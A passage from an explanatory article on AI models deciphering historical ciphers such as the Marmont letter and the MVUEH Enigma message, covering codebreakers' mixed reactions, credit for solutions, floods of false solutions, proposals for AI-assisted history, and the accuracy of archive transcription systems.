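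Anyone can check the two factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them, just as anyone who reads French can check Church's key by applying it to the letter. But nobody can test an attack that needs more than 2^1000 operations by running it. Green observed that such results need either a machine-checkable proof or a lot of experts' time, and he expects the human checking to slow progress.

The Marmont letter also certainly had a solution, because Eugène wrote it for Marmont to read. But a search for a weakness in a modern cipher may go on indefinitely because there is none to find. Even that search is useful, since a system that survives a determined attack deserves somewhat more trust. Green thinks this is an especially good time for AI to improve at such work, while the world is still replacing its public-key systems. A fault in a candidate like HAWK does much less harm if it is found before millions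 of devices depend on it.

Church could publish his key and script without endangering anyone. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and have restricted access to their findings, although they argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) cites a Reuters report that the NSA has already made the companies halt their AI research on cryptography and has proposed rules for resuming it.

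## What do codebreakers and historians think of it?

Few codebreakers or historians have commented publicly. The codebreakers who have are impressed, and at least two of them are also a little sad. The historians are more plainly pleased, because most of them see a cipher only as an obstacle to reading a document.

### Where "mixed feelings" comes from

The codebreaker Satoshi Tomokiyo was excited to see old problems solved but had "mixed feelings, because AI seems to have solved these difficult problems so easily", according to an AFP story that The Straits Times carried on 16 October. He also passed on the remark "I feel useless" from a fellow codebreaker, whom the story doesn't name.

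The headline is therefore based on one man, and the gloomiest line in the story is someone else's remark, reported secondhand. The only other codebreaker in it, Church, isn't sad at all. He told AFP he felt "an unbelievable sense of satisfaction and excitement" when he saw the result. AFP didn't quote George Lasry, Beáta Megyesi or Klaus Schmeh, who have all worked on old ciphers for years and would have been obvious people to ask.

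Tomokiyo is still a good source. He hears from many solvers because he keeps the list they work from, and he is on the programme committee of HistoCrypt, the conference on historical ciphers, as are Lasry and Schmeh. But his view may not be typical, because he collects unsolved ciphers and so has more to lose than most when other people's software solves them.

He was less hesitant on his own website, where he wrote that 2026 "will be remembered as a turning point for codebreaking of historical ciphers". A few weeks of solutions is a short time to base that judgement on, but he had just seen AI crack most of his own list, after watching it fail in February at a puzzle from a television series.

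### What other specialists expected

Before the autumn, specialists mostly talked about AI as an assistant. The linguist Michelle Waldispühl needed trial and error and her knowledge of old German to read von Wandersleben's letter from the Thirty Years' War. She described the work to Hiru News as "very much back and forth between the machine and the human validator", and added, "Maybe at some point AI can do it completely independently." In *Solving Historical Ciphers with AI*, published in June, the Slovak team also assessed ChatGPT as a tool for assisting researchers.

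Within months, the decoding of the Marmont letter and the Enigma message MVUEH came close to what Waldispühl had imagined. Frode Weierud, who runs the website where GPT-6 Astra found MVUEH, hadn't solved the message himself but was curious about how the model did. He wrote that he and his colleagues were "discovering amazing details" in its logs.

### What codebreakers may lose

For a hobbyist, much of the pleasure is in being the first person in centuries to read a letter. Anyone can still ignore Church's solution and work through the 24 rows by hand, but they won't be the first to read it. A chess player who loses to a computer can start another game, but only one solver can have this pleasure with each old letter.

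There are surely more letters to find, though, like Mary Stuart's, which lay for centuries in a French library under the wrong heading. Codebreakers also set puzzles for each other. On 1 February Tomokiyo posted one on Cryptiana that used a running key, which is a long passage of ordinary text. He had heard that people could solve such ciphers and wasn't convinced. By 7 February Matthew Brown, who had also solved William Perwich's letter, had recovered far more than the 20 consecutive words Tomokiyo asked for. A model might do this faster now, but the two men would have little reason to mind, since nobody needed the message.

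Tomokiyo himself was uncomfortable with how easy the decipherment looked. Vals AI, the testing company that had Claude Fable 5.1 solve Urquhart's Cyphral Distich, called that solution "quite embarrassing for humans in hindsight". But most solutions look easy in hindsight. In October 2025 Tomokiyo matched the symbols of a Venetian cipher of 1552 to its plaintext, which he had failed to do in 2020, and remarked that the first step no longer seemed so difficult. He also described some of his wrong guesses, while a headline about six hours leaves out the ones the model made.

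Church's explanation is that "what AI mostly brings is persistence". He seems to have meant this modestly, and it suggests that the model has no insight that people lack, but I doubt it would comfort the codebreaker who feels useless.

Many of these ciphers remained unsolved only because no one had spent a few weeks on them, so patience was a large part of what hobbyists could contribute.

Still, "useless" is too strong. A model can't find papers that nobody has put online, however long it searches, and people who know the archives will keep making finds like Sergey Ryabov's second Danzay letter.

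A loss of skill could matter more in the long run. Codebreakers who hand the work to a model get less practice, and someone still has to tell good solutions from bad ones. Tomokiyo could review Church's letter because he had spent years on similar ciphers. If newcomers learn only to write prompts, there may be few such reviewers in twenty years. Lehning describes a similar decline in France after the *cabinet noir* closed.

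So far there is no evidence of such a decline, and codebreakers have long used software without losing their skills. Brown began his attack on the running-key puzzle with a program that tried long words from a dictionary, then extended the fragments by hand. Software also let Tomokiyo work in languages he doesn't know. He uses machine translation for German articles, and he reconstructed the cipher of the Venetian letter although he couldn't read its Italian plaintext.

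### Who gets the credit?

Headlines credit "AI" with decoding the Marmont letter, although the model started from Daniel Tant's partial key and a plate that Vilcoq had published in 1969. The codebreakers in AFP's story have some reason to complain about this, but none of them does.

The simplest remedy is to cite earlier work, and Church does. His write-up has more than two dozen numbered references.

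Crediting sources is harder when nobody knows what the model used. While it was breaking MVUEH, GPT-6 Astra's output mentioned a private collection that Weierud couldn't identify. A human codebreaker could be asked about the source. If the model used a clue from someone's unpublished notes, that person may never be credited.

### The flood of false solutions

Jim Sanborn, the sculptor of Kryptos, has suffered the most from this. Even before chatbots, according to Cryptiana, uninvited visitors came to his home and some people threatened his life to get the secret, so he installed panic buttons, motion sensors and cameras. The chatbot solutions that led to his $50 fee added to the burden. At 79 he decided to sell the secret, saying he no longer had the "physical, mental or financial resources" to keep it.

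People can now produce a false solution with almost no effort, but someone still has to spend time rejecting it. Reviewing 20,000 solutions at one minute each would take 333 hours, more than eight working weeks. Sanborn has an easier job than most reviewers because he knows the right answer and can dismiss a wrong one at a glance. Tomokiyo has to check a proposed solution without knowing what the letter says.

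Better models may produce less nonsense, since they can test their own guesses. But the remaining mistakes will probably be harder to spot, because a wrong solution in fluent French could take days to reject, while gibberish takes seconds.

A fee works for a famous sculpture, but it would drive away the volunteers that a site like Cryptiana depends on. A better rule is to ask every solver for the full key and the transcription, so that a reviewer can test them on a few rows before spending more time. Church supplied both, and his write-up includes a part called "The soft spots". Where the cipher comes from matters too. In the argument over the Cyphral Distich, a commenter on a post by Schneier (2026) accepted that AI might have found a real structure, but wrote that such work "still needs copy-specific provenance and reproducibility", meaning that someone should repeat the result using a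 particular surviving copy of the book.

The flood also makes people suspicious of correct solutions. Bored Panda wrote that the Marmont case had people "wondering if a bit of fraud was involved". The sceptics who said someone had decoded the letter years ago may have been thinking of Napoleon's order of 16 March, which lists the same armies.

### The "Rosetta Stone" remark

Live Science reported that historians were excited about what AI could do for coded messages in general. Its headline included the phrase "a kind of Rosetta Stone", which appears to come from the historian it asked for an opinion.

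The praise is clear enough, but the comparison is slightly off. French soldiers found the Rosetta Stone in Egypt in 1799, when Marmont was serving there. It carries the same decree in Greek and in two Egyptian scripts, so scholars could use the Greek, which they knew, to work out the Egyptian. In the Marmont case, Tant's partial key served that purpose, and GPT-6 Astra's role was that of Jean-François Champollion, who used the stone to decipher hieroglyphs.

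The remark also suggests that one success will make many other texts readable. The method may do that, but the key is unlikely to, because only two men seem to have used it.

Nikolai Promyslov, a Russian historian and the rector of a humanities university in Moscow, gave a more everyday explanation. *Историк объяснил, почему шифровку Наполеона не могли прочитать 217 лет* (Мамаев, 2026) quotes him as saying that reading such a letter without its key takes a great many attempts, which AI can make quickly. This agrees with Church's point about persistence. But Promyslov was talking about ciphers of the period in general, with keys based on a book or a secret word, whereas the Marmont cipher used only a table of signs.

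### Breen's case for joint projects

The historian Benjamin Breen has made the most detailed argument for using AI in this kind of research. In *AI labs need to start funding historical research* (2026), he proposed that groups of historians work with the newest models, and that AI companies and funding agencies pay for it. He expects many advances, some of them important. The Marmont letter isn't among his examples because he published on 24 September, six days before Church's announcement.

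Breen used to make more modest claims about AI. The magazine Reason earlier quoted his advice to treat it as a "polymathic research assistant" that supplies leads and doesn't replace the historian. One of his examples was an AI-made chart that was useful even though the AI had trouble with hard-to-read page numbers. He now thinks the models can help solve historical problems, and says this wasn't true as recently as last year.

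He doesn't think they can solve just any problem, and he sets out five conditions for a suitable one. This table applies these conditions to the Marmont letter and to a case Breen tried himself, *Liber Loagaeth*, a mysterious book that belonged to the Elizabethan scholar and occultist John Dee.

| Breen's condition | Marmont letter | *Liber Loagaeth* |
|---|---|---|
| Experts have already identified the problem | yes, it was on Tomokiyo's list | yes, it is a well-known puzzle |
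| The material is online | yes, but hard to find | yes, in a full transcription |
| It suits the models' strengths, such as languages, mathematics and long searches | yes | yes |
| Writing a program helps | yes, to search for the key | yes, to count repeated characters |
| Someone can clearly prove or disprove the answer | yes, by applying the key | only in part |

Breen considers the last condition the most important and thinks it largely explains why AI has done so well in mathematics but not in the humanities. It also rules out many of the questions historians care about most. Historians can test a key to the Marmont letter by checking whether it produces French, but they have no similar test for explanations of why Austria went to war in 1809.

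Dee believed that angels dictated *Liber Loagaeth* in their own language through his assistant Edward Kelley. GPT-6 Astra concluded that it isn't in code and consists almost entirely of nonsense syllables. The model also compared the text with Dee's diary and found that Kelley repeated himself more after a certain date, apparently out of laziness.

Breen finds this believable because he already regarded Kelley as a charlatan. The claim is much weaker than a decipherment, though. Anyone can recount the repetitions, but it is hard to prove that there is no message, and Kelley's tiredness isn't the only possible explanation for the repetitions.

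Breen sees two uses besides codebreaking. One is tracing a text through translations and adaptations. He used GPT-6 Astra to identify a French alchemical text as the source of a passage that Isaac Newton had freely translated into Latin. He is right to say only that nobody "seems" to have made the connection before, because the field has so much specialist literature.

The other use, which he thinks may matter most, is connecting findings that specialists in separate fields have published without noticing each other's work. His example is MVUEH, where he argues that the breakthrough came from noticing all the available information. He points to a note on Weierud's website about newly found radio messages in the German archives. His argument is only partly convincing, because the model did have to find a related message, but Weierud doubts that the archive files mattered.

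Breen also warns that the models keep working on a solution as far as they can, often in ways that experts find hard to trace. Historians have to cite the sources of their evidence. If the model can't show where a piece of evidence came from, someone has to find the source again before anyone can safely use it. Steven Lubar, a historian at Brown University, told Reason that AI does "a pretty decent job" on narrow tasks when the historian gives it the document to work on. Providing the document also makes the AI's answers easier to check.

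### Three archive projects

AFP's story presents the Marmont letter alongside three much larger projects, none of which involves secret writing. Their texts are either too fragile to open or have too many pages for people to copy.

The Herculaneum scrolls are hundreds of papyrus rolls that the eruption of Vesuvius turned to charcoal in 79 AD. Unrolling them could destroy them, so researchers X-ray the closed rolls and use AI to find the writing inside. In June 2026 a team in Italy announced that it had virtually unrolled a whole scroll for the first time. The text is a work on ethics.

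The largest project covers 10 million pages of Hebrew manuscripts. Its leader, Daniel Stoekl Ben Ezra of the École Pratique des Hautes Études in Paris, told AFP that no human could process that much. He hopes a searchable collection will reveal links between people, places and ideas, and compares it to a "huge Facebook of the past".

The third project, e-NDP, has trained an AI system to transcribe 14,600 Latin pages from the medieval archives of Notre-Dame in Paris. The pages are notaries' minutes, full of abbreviations and technical terms. The project has already provided information about the cathedral's building work, its staff and the care of abandoned children. Its leader, the historian Julie Claustre, estimates that the same work would take several decades by hand.

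Her estimate is reasonable. Cécile Pierrot's pace with an unfamiliar cipher is two pages a day. At that rate, one person working 220 days a year would need 33 years for the Notre-Dame pages and more than 22,000 years for the Hebrew manuscripts.

### What 88 to 94% accuracy means for a reader

The Notre-Dame system recognizes 88% to 94% of characters correctly, which means it makes several mistakes in a typical line.

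The effect on whole words is larger, because one wrong letter is enough to spoil a word. If each character is right with probability *p*, and the mistakes are independent, the chance that a word of *n* letters is entirely right is

*p*^*n*

The next table gives the results for a six-letter word. The last row uses the accuracy that Lasry's program reached on Mary Stuart's letters, for comparison.

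| Characters right | Six-letter words entirely right | Six-letter words with at most one wrong letter |
|---|---|---|
| 88% | 46% | 84% |
| 94% | 69% | 95% |
| 97.5% | 86% | 99% |

Real mistakes tend to cluster in faded or cramped passages, so the share of perfect words is probably somewhat higher than this. Still, a historian who searches for an exact spelling may miss a third to a half of the occurrences of a six-letter word. A search that allows one wrong letter finds most of them but also returns some false matches.

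This is good enough for many purposes. Someone who knows Latin can usually follow a sentence with a few wrong letters, and a historian looking for a topic only has to find some of the relevant pages. If a six-letter word occurs five times in a register, an exact search has about a 96% chance of finding at least one occurrence, even at the lower accuracy. Names, dates and sums of money are riskier, because the rest of the sentence often doesn't reveal a mistake. Anyone who quotes an entry should check the picture of the page first.

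Counting words is riskier still. Claustre told AFP that the automation is "not just a time-saver" because it makes new kinds of inquiry possible, and one obvious kind is tracking how often a word appears over the centuries. Suppose the system reads 88% of letters correctly in one notary's handwriting and 94% in his successor's. An exact search for a six-letter word would then find about 50% more matches under the second notary, even if both men used it equally often. A historian could mistake that for a change in the life of the cathedral. To check, the historian would have to transcribe a sample of each notary's pages by hand and measure how many words the system had missed.
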